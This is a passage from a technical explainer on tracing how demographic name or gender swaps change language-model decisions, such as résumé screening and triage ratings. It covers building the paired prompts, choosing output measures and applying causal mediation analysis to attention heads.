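# Tracing how a demographic substitution changes a language model's output, and where to intervene

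## What is being located, and where in the model it could be

A large language model can give different answers to two prompts that differ only in the words signaling a person's race, gender or other demographic attribute. In a demographic substitution, or swap, a researcher changes the name, the pronoun or the stated group and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Economists have long tested human employers the same way, by sending out matching résumés under different names. With a language model, anyone who has the weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also record the values it computes between the swapped words and the answer, change some of them and run the model again. The aim is a localization, a claim that particular parts of the model carry the effect of the swap. Researchers usually hope to repair something there.

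Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, print one case in full. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to screen candidates for an IT job at Meta with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview slots. The same résumé went in twice. Under the name Tamika Williams (She/her) the answer was Yes, and under Todd Baker (He/him) it was No. Both written explanations list much the same weaknesses, a military background and an unpolished résumé, which in one case don't matter much and in the other are grounds for rejection. Neither mentions race or gender. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés where the decision flipped with the demographic signal and found no explanation that did, so reading what the model writes about its decision is not much help. (This pair also changes race and gender together, so it can't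 show which of them mattered.)

Claude's weights are not public, so work on model internals uses models with public weights. The prompts in this work are often simpler, asking for only "Yes" or "No" and ending with "Answer:", so that the whole decision is one word.

### From the name to the answer

Before a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) covers almost half a million first names and 12 tokenizers. It reports that whether a name gets its own token varied by model and across race- and gender-associated groups of names, even after accounting for frequency and length. One name in a pair may therefore fill one token position and the other three, which would shift every later word by two positions.

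Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Gemma 2B, a small Google model). This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out some normalization, and following the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a layer updates the vector x at one position in two steps:

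x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, combines the vectors at those positions using these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. Some of the head's parameters determine how much weight each position gets, and others determine what information is copied. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons turns the incoming vector into a single number and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to the same position,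 so that an MLP block can combine them into the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Layers, heads, MLP blocks and neurons are components, meaning parts a researcher can intervene on, and the numbers they produce at a position are activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the score for "Yes" is 0.4 above the score for "No". The odds are then e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, in favor of Yes. If the swap lowers the gap by 0.7, to −0.3, the odds become about 1.35 to 1 in favor of No. The answer flips, but the same shift would not change the answer for a résumé where the gap started at 3.

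This layout narrows the search considerably. The original run is the model's computation on the Williams prompt, and the swapped run is its computation on the Baker prompt. At the input, the runs differ only at the swapped words. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so everything before the name is identical in the two runs. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. If the two runs differ at "Answer:", at least one attention head carried the difference there.

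Geva and colleagues traced how this happens for facts in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLP blocks added many of the subject's attributes to the representation at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then moved the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt. When the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. This finding about company facts may not extend to résumés, but if it does, the last token of "Tamika Williams" would gather associations with race and gender in the early layers, and later heads would pass some of them on.

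Nguyen and Tan (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave Gemma 2B fictional college and job applicants and searched for a part of the activation that encodes race. They measured how often replacing only that part produced the same answer as replacing the name. This score reached 66% at the last token of the name and 85% at the final token of the prompt, in layer 10 of 18. At many other places it was no better than chance. They suspect the score at the name is too low, because names of different lengths don't line up between prompts. The score at the final token is high partly because race can't affect the answer without affecting the vector that produces it. A high score there is therefore little evidence of how race information reaches that point, and the part replaced there may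 encode something closer to the model's decision about the applicant than the applicant's race.

Where the attribute ends up also depends on which positions the model takes its output from. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studied encoders that score documents against a search query. In a model that takes its result from a single summary token, the effect faded at the gendered word over the layers and grew at the summary token. In a model that averages over all positions, the effect stayed at the gendered word, since the information did not have to move to another position.

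The location also varies by attribute. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that altering a single MLP block, in layer 18 of the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct, could change the gender of the patients the model described. Race appeared in layer 4 and again in layers 18 to 20, and altering a single layer had less effect.

### Several routes at once

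Every component adds to the same stream, so many of them can push the answer the same way. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found four separate mechanisms behind simple factual answers in Pythia-2.8b. Most could not produce the right answer alone, but their sum could. Some heads retrieved the same kind of attribute whatever the question was, so one still supplied "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asked for his country. Information about the subject also spread to the words after it, where other heads picked it up. On a résumé, the final token might get the attribute from the first name, the pronoun, the email address, or a later line that earlier layers have already mixed it into, so blocking one of these sources leaves the others available.

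The routes also interact. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which removing ten heads that retrieve information did less harm than expected. The rest of the network made up 0.97 logits of the loss, and 0.51 of that was a net increase from other heads and MLP blocks. Researchers often call this self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes instead that some components already push against others in the intact model, and that removing one side exposes the balance. Neither experiment involved demographics, but on both accounts, the drop after removing a component is a poor measure of how much it contributed.

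### A concept as a direction

An activation with 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A concept can correspond to a direction in that space, not necessarily along a single dimension. The usual way to find such a direction is to average the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length one gives a concept direction u. The projection of an activation h onto u is the inner product h · u, which is the length of h along that direction.

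Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average activation is (3, 1) for résumés with women's names and (1, 1) for those with men's. The difference is (2, 0), so u is (1, 0). An activation of (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5 onto u, because the second coordinate of u is zero. That is nearer the women's average of 3 than the men's average of 1.

Karvonen and Marks built race and gender directions in roughly this way from short synthetic scenarios. Changing activations along them reduced bias on real résumés, including those where the only hint of race was a college affiliation such as Morehouse, so the directions evidently captured more than a list of names. It is harder to say what else they capture, because a difference of averages picks up anything that differs between the groups. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) used a classifier to find directions for race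 and then looked for neurons that write along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron on the "Asian" direction promotes the words "China" and "Beijing", and another promotes surnames such as Li, Huang and Wang, so the direction partly reflects geography and the spelling of names.

Work on directions like these goes back to word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in these embeddings and removed it from words that should be neutral. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied which attention heads and neurons inside GPT-2 transmit gender bias to the next word. Researchers have recently studied similar questions in models that make decisions about people.

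### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Finding race in a model's activations can feel like finding the cause of its bias. There are really three questions here, and a place in the model can be the answer to one without being the answer to the others:

1. Where can someone read the attribute from the activations?
2. Where does changing the activations change the output?
3. Where does a change correct the behavior without doing damage?

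The standard tool for reading an attribute from a model's activations is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from them. A probe on the name tokens at the first layer could distinguish Tamika from Todd, but that would show only that the names are different. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe at a deeper layer may respond to something that merely correlates with the attribute, and that later layers may never use what the probe detects.

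Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The change that passes through one component is its indirect effect. Reading information from activations and intervening on them sometimes identify the same part of the model. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), which compares 1,034 pairs of prompts with different gender-associated wording, information about the wording was easiest to read at layer 5 of 28, and patching the early layers changed the output most. This measure counts any shift in the output, so it doesn't show that those layers are responsible for unfair treatment in particular. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), by contrast, many of the features a probe relied on had little effect on the behavior, though a smaller set influenced both the probe and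 the behavior.

A feature can also contribute to bias without recognizing a demographic group. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines how names affect the professions a model predicts. Removing features that responded to technical and academic content cut the bias by 6 to 34%. A search for features that recognize ethnic names would have missed them.

Correcting bias requires more than either. Hu and colleagues reversed the sign of the race-related neurons they had found, which changed some predictions but left substantial bias. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) reduced biased output by removing components from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, but the removal also affected the recognition of names in text and judgments of grammar. In a medical model studied in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), 88% of a signal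 that marked one type of failure overlapped with what the model needed for the task, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

### What "correct" can mean

The simplest standard is that a model's answer should not change when a sensitive attribute does, a principle Vig and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. This is easy to check, but it leaves open which answer to give, since a model can pass by answering either Yes or No to both Williams and Baker. For example, when Nguyen and Tan added a sentence to the admissions prompt disavowing affirmative action, Gemma's racial gap fell to zero because the model rejected every applicant.

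A stricter standard is the answer the model would give without the attribute. This standard specifies a single answer, but nobody can observe it directly. Deleting the name leaves the college and other clues in place, so researchers choose a neutral value instead. Karvonen and Marks set the projection to the midpoint between the two groups, and Nguyen and Tan averaged over four races. Before averaging, Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants, 58% of Asian applicants, about 52% of Latino applicants and about 50% of Black applicants. Afterwards, all four rates were between 57.5% and 63%, close to the top of the old range. A model blind to race might have admitted applicants at similar rates, or the average activation might just happen to favor admission.

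Sometimes the attribute belongs in the answer, and the model should use it only where it is relevant. A patient's sex matters for prostate cancer and preeclampsia. Ahsan and colleagues cite earlier research on rheumatoid arthritis, where about 66% of patients are women, but GPT-4 made the patient a woman in 97% of its descriptions. The model should account for sex here without exaggerating the difference. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) separates "she" for a woman, which follows from the meaning of the word, from "she" for a nurse, which is a stereotype. In the models tested, the two rely on largely the same components, and removing the neurons most relevant to the stereotype sharply reduced the models' ability to get the factual cases right.

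For disability, the right behavior is unclear even in hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones. Equal treatment would close that gap. But US disability law emphasizes reasonable accommodation rather than merely identical treatment, and a model that ignored the disability couldn't take accommodation into account.

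## Building the swapped prompts and showing there is an effect to trace

Prompts paired for tracing should differ in only one attribute, unlike the Williams and Baker résumés, which differed in both race and gender. The swap should also change the answer more than a harmless edit to the same prompt would. Otherwise, tracing may identify parts of the model that respond to any change in wording.

### Making the pairs

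A prompt can state the attribute ("a 59-year-old woman") or imply it with a name. Explicit terms are easier to trace because they usually have the same number of tokens in both prompts and the model doesn't have to infer the attribute. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) states demographics outright to test how models use the information rather than whether they infer it. Names are closer to what a model sees on a real résumé, and they can change the result. When the researchers added names, models treated equally qualified candidates the same about 6 percentage points less often.

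A researcher could change the name Tamika to DeShawn to test gender, or to Emily to test race. Pronouns and titles have to change to match, because if DeShawn's résumé still says "she", the two versions differ in coherence as well as gender. One pair of names is not enough, since any two names also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute. With ten or twenty names per group, the researcher can check whether the effect holds for most of them or comes from one or two.

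The two names in a pair should have the same number of tokens in the studied model's tokenizer, so that activations from the two runs line up. Matching token counts matters more for tracing than for measuring behavior. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that token length had little effect on which name small open models chose. But names that fit in one token tend to be common, so it is worth measuring the effect on a broad list of names first, then checking that the matched pairs show a similar effect.

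The last step is to remove cases where the attribute should affect the answer. Otherwise, tracing may identify the parts of the model that use the attribute correctly.

### An example from emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026) followed much of this procedure in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,368 short patient descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department and asked five models to rate each from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They added first names that fit each patient's gender and race, because the records contain none. In one pair, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", with the same abdominal pain and vital signs. They left 22 patients unpaired because their complaints involved pregnancy or organs such as the ovaries or prostate.

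For two of the models, they also changed the gender without the name, and the name without the gender. The gender-only swap isolates the explicit term, but it produces unusual patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male". These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.1:

| What differs between the two versions | Pairs with different ratings | Flips against women per flip against men |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |
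| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only (same gender and race) | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Nothing (name, age and gender removed) | 11.9% | 1.00 |

A flip against women means the woman's version got the less urgent rating. The full swap produced about 765 of these flips and 355 in the other direction.

The last row shows the results with name, age and gender removed. The two versions should then be identical, yet their ratings still differed 11.9% of the time. Models on commercial servers don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off. Young and Matthews present this condition as a possible remedy for bias, but it also works as a check on noise. DeepSeek's flip rate after the swap was about the same, at 12%, so that rate is not evidence of gender bias. The evidence is the direction of the flips, because the accidental ones split evenly and the ones after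 the swap did not.

They measured noise directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, by submitting 500 descriptions twice. Of 499 valid pairs, 2 got different ratings, or 0.4%. Noise in other models may be far higher. Nemotron-3-Super gave different ratings to 43.8% of the swapped pairs and to 63.5% of the pairs with nothing left to swap. (Without the patient's age, the model may also have been less certain.)

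Gemini's flip rate was 11.7% for the full swap but 19.2% when only gender changed. Young and Matthews attribute the difference to a matching name stabilizing the model's answers. But the gender-only prompts went through a different server, and the two other conditions on that server also had flip rates near 18%, so the server may explain much of the increase. Someone with the weights can avoid most such problems by running every version on the same machine and reading the logits directly.

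### What else changes with a name

First names also suggest a birth decade. The models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested generally preferred names popular in the 1980s to names from the 2010s, and common names to rarer ones. If the women's names on a list are newer than the men's, the swap changes apparent age along with gender.

A résumé without a name can still reveal ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added lines for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, making 4,000 variants for four ethnicities and two genders. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity from these lines with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.972 and gender with a score of 0.980, compared with 0.130 and 0.472 without them. The language line was enough to identify ethnicity. The gender score depended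 on the other lines, rising to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally did better than those with Malay and Indian markers. This may not be an effect of ethnicity alone, because the markers also change social class. Some of the Caucasian résumés mention sailing or dressage, while some of the Malay ones mention motorcycle maintenance or caring for younger siblings. Other markers, such as a robotics club, may suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on four models with the language line as the only marker, using jobs that didn't require a particular language. The Chinese version still did best in all four, beating the worst group by 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. This comparison may still not isolate ethnicity, since Mandarin may be useful in a Singapore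 office even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

Swapping colleges raises the same difficulty, because replacing Morehouse with another college may change the school's prestige, size and location as well as the likely race of its graduates. Two safeguards are to use several colleges of similar selectivity for each group, and to add a control swap between two colleges that differ in prestige but enroll demographically similar students. The control swap shows how much prestige alone changes the output.

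A neutral version is also hard to write. Tan and colleagues left the extra lines out of theirs because almost any hobby has some demographic association. But in the head-to-head comparisons, the résumés for all four ethnic groups beat the neutral one on average, which suggests that models reward having the extra section. Comparing the groups with one another avoids this problem.

### Measuring the change in the output

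Suppose the model answers Yes or No. The *logit difference* is the score for Yes minus the score for No, and the effect of the swap on a prompt is the change in this difference. This measure detects shifts too small to change the answer, and its sign shows who benefits. It also suits tracing because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. The size of the effect alone is a poor guide to whether the decision changes, because that also depends on how close the two scores were before the swap. The measure can also miss a shift from both Yes and No to a third answer, such as "Maybe".

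The *probability ratio*, P(Yes)/P(No), carries the same information because it equals e raised to the logit difference. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of this kind. Averaging it across prompts is misleading. If the swap raises the logit difference by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, it multiplies the ratio by 7.4 on the first and by 0.14 on the second. The average multiplier is 3.8, which looks like strong favoritism even though the two shifts in logit difference cancel.

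*KL divergence* compares the whole distribution of answers before the swap (P) with the distribution after it (Q):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · ln(P(k) / Q(k)), summed over the possible answers k

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects shifts toward any answer, but it doesn't indicate which group benefits. It is 0.020 whether the probability of "Yes" rises from 50% to 60% or falls to 40%. Over the full vocabulary, it also counts trivial changes such as "Yes" becoming "yes". The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that stays between 0 and 1.

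The *acceptance-rate gap* is the share of candidates accepted with one group's names minus the share accepted with the other's. (With more groups, there are several gaps to combine, as in Nguyen and Tan's BiasScore.) This is the easiest measure to explain to an employer, but it can be zero while the swap changes many decisions. Here is an invented example with 100 résumés:

| | 50 nursing résumés | 50 engineering résumés | All 100 |
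|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted with a woman's name | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Accepted with a man's name | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Gap | +40 points | −40 points | 0 |
| Decisions that flip | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The model discriminates in both nursing and engineering, but the overall gap is zero. If the shifts in the two occupations are equal and opposite, the average logit difference doesn't change either. Tracing all 100 pairs together could then miss the component responsible because its effects on the two occupations would cancel, whereas tracing each occupation separately would find it.

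Flips in both directions can also be noise. For Nemotron, the share of patients rated 1 or 2 differed by only 0.7 percentage points between women and men, even though 43.8% of pairs flipped. Pairs of identical prompts flipped even more often, so there may be no hidden pattern.

### Comparing the swap with a harmless rewording

Even without server noise, a model may change its answer because the prompt was edited, rather than because the attribute changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender shouldn't affect the answer. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap and 14.1% of the time when they reworded a sentence instead, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a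 small but significant difference.

Yang and colleagues argue that no edit changes only gender. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes the exact words the model processes, and there are many ways to write the same swap, which might have different effects. This is a familiar problem in causal inference, where "the effect of a treatment" isn't well defined if different versions of the treatment give different results. Yang and colleagues leave the effect of wording in, measure how large it usually is, and test whether the effect of the swap is larger.

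For each prompt, they calculate the share of tokens that the swap changes and have GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changes about the same share. In one patient's message, the gender swap alters 1 token out of 58, so the paraphrase only turns a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. Matching the length of the edit matters. On one question to Llama-3.1-8B, about whether the patient could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. The researchers then compute, for every prompt,

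Δ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, reworded)

where d is the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, and test whether the average Δ is above zero. To check that the method can detect a real effect, they swapped the gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far above the baseline.

Several published findings held up less well. On MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests that covered swapping gender, removing it and changing the writing style. Only 5 were significant, and all 5 involved more colorful language in the smaller model. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 high-stakes decisions, none of the 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline, although changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of Yes by 1.00 in the larger Llama model.

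One effect clearly survived. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that the person was a professor rather than a nurse by about 0.5 in two Qwen3 models. This shift was small but very consistent across 4,472 biographies. It hardly affected the answers, because logit differences varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to the next. In the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

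The null results don't rule out a demographic effect. The medical samples were small, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning inflates the baseline that the swap's effect has to exceed. The DiscrimEval tests also don't measure the direction of a shift. Suppose a swap shifts the output on each of four prompts by +1, while rewording shifts it by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The shifts are equally large, so a test based on divergence may find no difference, even though only the swap favors one group.

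For tracing, it is therefore better to compare signed changes in the logit difference. The paraphrase is still necessary because rewording can also push answers consistently in one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, paraphrasing shifted the probability of denying treatment in all 28 comparisons, and each shift was significant before correction for multiple tests.

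### The order of the candidates

Prompts that ask a model to choose between two people also need to control for the order in which the people are listed. Bhargava and colleagues gave six models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalized group. They scored the choices from +1 (always the privileged candidate) to −1 (always the marginalized one), leaving out cases in which the model treated them equally. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored one candidate in hiring, it usually favored the one listed first, scoring +0.68 with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with the order reversed. Testing only the first order would have made this look like discrimination against the marginalized group.

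Half the sum of these scores is the part due to demographics, and half the difference is the part due to position:

Demographics: (0.68 + (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ −0.11

Position: (0.68 − (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ +0.80

Sonnet strongly favored whoever came first and leaned slightly toward the marginalized candidate. In hiring, all six models showed this pattern, with position scores from +0.42 to +0.80 and demographic scores from −0.11 to −0.58. The small models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested also favored the first of two names, with odds ranging from 2.5 to 1 to 22 to 1.

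If a swap also changes the candidates' order, patching may mostly find components that track position. Running every comparison in both orders, as Tan and colleagues did, lets the position effect cancel out. Asking about one candidate at a time avoids it.

### When an effect is ready to trace

None of these studies sets a threshold for tracing, but their results suggest a rule. An effect is ready to trace if it meets three conditions:

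1. The average signed shift from the swap, minus the average shift from a matched rewording, is at least four standard errors from zero.
2. The shift keeps its sign for most names, in both candidate orders and on a fresh set of prompts.
3. The shift is large enough to change some real decisions.

Suppose that, over 200 résumés, the swap lowers the logit difference by 0.75 on average and rewording lowers it by 0.05, so the swap lowers it by 0.70 more. If this gap varies across résumés with a standard deviation of 2, its standard error is 2/√200, or about 0.14, and the gap is five standard errors from zero. The biographies easily pass this part of the test but barely meet the third condition. Tracing the effect in the biographies could still show how the model associates gender with occupation, but correcting it would change few answers.

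The cutoff of four standard errors is a judgment call. The usual cutoff of two is too lenient because researchers often report a component's contribution as a share of the total effect, which is the change in the output when they swap the prompt without intervening inside the model. A component that contributes 0.07 accounts for 10% of a total effect of 0.70, but if the total is only 0.05, an accidental shift of the same size looks like 140%.

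Keeping only the pairs that flipped raises the total effect, but it can also select for chance differences. In DeepSeek's triage ratings, repeating an identical prompt changed the rating about as often as swapping the demographic did, so most of the pairs kept this way would have flipped by chance. It is safer to use half of the prompts to choose a subgroup, such as nursing jobs, and the other half to confirm the effect. If no effect is confirmed, the prompts may be too simple, since Karvonen and Marks found that bias can appear when realistic company details are added.

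## Splitting the effect with causal mediation analysis

Once a researcher has confirmed that a swap has an effect, they can use causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to study how much of that effect passes through one part of the model. Vig and colleagues, who adapted the method to language models, explain it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug treats a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

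To separate the two, a doctor would need to know how a patient would do on the drug while taking only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. No trial can observe this, because each patient either took the drug or didn't. A researcher can measure the equivalent in a language model by running the same prompt as often as necessary and setting any component to any value. The swap corresponds to the drug, the component to the aspirin, and the model's answer to the patient's health.

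### Three effects and four runs

Let Y be the output measure, here the score for Yes minus the score for No. Two ordinary runs give Y(original) and Y(swapped). For a component M there are also two mixed runs. Y(original, M swapped) is the result when the prompt is the original one but M's output comes from the swapped run, and Y(swapped, M original) is the reverse. The three effects are differences between these runs:

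Total effect = Y(swapped) − Y(original)

Indirect effect of M = Y(original, M swapped) − Y(original)

Direct effect = Y(swapped, M original) − Y(original)

To measure the indirect effect, the researcher runs the swapped prompt and saves M's output, then runs the original prompt, replacing M's output with the saved one. All later layers compute their values from this replacement, so the indirect effect includes any changes it causes in later components. A head can have a large indirect effect without adding anything directly to the final scores, if a later head uses its output.

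The term "direct effect" is slightly misleading because it covers every path that doesn't go through M, including paths through all the other heads and MLP blocks in the model.

The two ordinary runs serve for every component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, so measuring all their indirect effects on one pair of prompts takes 146 runs, and the direct effects take another 144. (The results also depend on the token positions patched and on which run supplies the activations.)

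A mixed run is artificial because one component responds to one prompt while the rest of the model responds to another. Perhaps no real prompt would produce that combination. For this reason, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses mediation to study gender cues in images, claims only to measure how the output changes when activations are replaced, not to identify natural causal pathways.

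### Heads that work together

Here is an invented example. Heads A and B are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output.

| Run | Yes minus No | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −2 | |
| Swapped prompt | +2 | +4 |
| Original prompt, head A from the swapped run | −1 | +1 |
| Original prompt, head B from the swapped run | −1 | +1 |
| Original prompt, both heads from the swapped run | +1.5 | +3.5 |
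| Swapped prompt, head A from the original run | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The total effect is 4. The separate effects of A and B add up to 2, but replacing both heads together adds 3.5. The extra 1.5 is an interaction. It could come from a neuron in a later MLP block that activates only when both heads together push its input past a threshold. There is no obvious way to divide the 1.5 between A and B, because A adds 1 if B has its original value and 2.5 if B has its swapped value. The remaining 0.5 of the total comes from elsewhere in the model.

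Interaction also means that the direct and indirect effects of a single head need not sum to the total. From the last row, A's direct effect is 1.5. Its indirect effect is 1, so 1.5 is missing. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact formula:

Total effect = indirect effect + direct effect + interaction

Interaction = Y(swapped) − Y(original, M swapped) − Y(swapped, M original) + Y(original)

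For head A the interaction is 2 + 1 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which makes up the difference.

Copying head A's swapped value into the original run produces 1 of the 4 points, or 25% of the effect. Resetting it in the swapped run removes 2.5 of the 4, or 62.5%. Both are correct measures of how much of the effect A carries, but papers name them differently. Vig and colleagues, following Pearl, call the first the natural indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use that name for the second and call the first the "pure" indirect effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* computes the direct effect as the total minus the indirect effect, which would give 3 for head A instead of 1.5 because it counts the interaction as direct. It helps to check which runs each paper subtracted before comparing their percentages.

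The two figures can differ greatly in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Copying one head's output into the run on an altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, but replacing that head's output in the intact run lowered it by only 0.29. The head ranked first of 144 by one calculation and twelfth by the other.

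They also prove that the interaction is zero if the swap doesn't change M, if it doesn't change anything that bypasses M, or if the rest of the model responds linearly to both changes. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the curvature of the later computation, so smaller edits should cause less interaction. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two ways of ranking GPT-2's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, the correlation was 0.603, so the choice of calculation can change which heads appear to matter for a demographic swap.

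### Heads that stand in for each other

Another invented pair, heads C and D, has the same total effect of 4. Both heads respond to the name Tamika Williams, and either one is enough to hold the score at −2. Replacing either head alone leaves the score at −2, because the other still holds it there. Replacing both raises the score to +2. Each head has an indirect effect of zero, but their joint effect is 4, so a search that tests one head at a time would miss them both.

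The direct effect leads to the opposite conclusion. If the researcher runs the swapped prompt and resets only C to its original value, the score falls back to −2, so C's direct effect is also zero. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) suggests that a small direct effect can mean the mediator captures most of the total. By that rule, C and D each carry the whole effect, yet each has an indirect effect of zero because all 4 points come from the interaction between them.

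Redundancy can also make the sum too large. If either head's *swapped* value were enough to raise the score to +2, each head would have an indirect effect of 4, and the sum would be 8, although the total effect is only 4.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates overdetermination with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers hadn't. Removing Suzy's throw makes it possible to discover that Billy's was a backup.

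GPT-2 has heads that behave like Billy's rock in the second case. In experiments by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, one backup head contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 after they replaced the outputs of the main heads for the task. Another lowered the logit difference by 0.36 before the replacement and raised it by 0.24 afterwards. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of true overdetermination in a large language model. He points out that several causes of one output usually add up, so each has some effect of its own.

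Testing every combination would give a definitive answer, but GPT-2 small alone has more than 700 trillion possible sets of ten heads. Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. One takes the heads with the largest individual effects. The other, a greedy search, starts with the best head and repeatedly adds the head that most increases the combined effect. The greedy search can pick up some interactions between heads but needs many more runs.

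In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for the whole set of heads at once. They assign each head a number between 0 (its original value) and 1 (its swapped value), adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent, and add a penalty that pushes them toward 0 or 1 and keeps the set small. On one gender-bias dataset with GPT-2 medium, this took under 2 minutes and found a set nearly as good as the one from the greedy search, which took about 6 hours.

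Their results show that ranking heads individually can work badly. In Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, patching the top 10% of heads by individual effect raised the ratio of anti-stereotypical to stereotypical continuations by 45%. Patching the top 40% raised it by only 37%, while patching a jointly chosen 40% raised it by 245%. The gap between the two selection methods was much smaller in the GPT-2 models, though it grew with model size.

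### Gender bias in GPT-2

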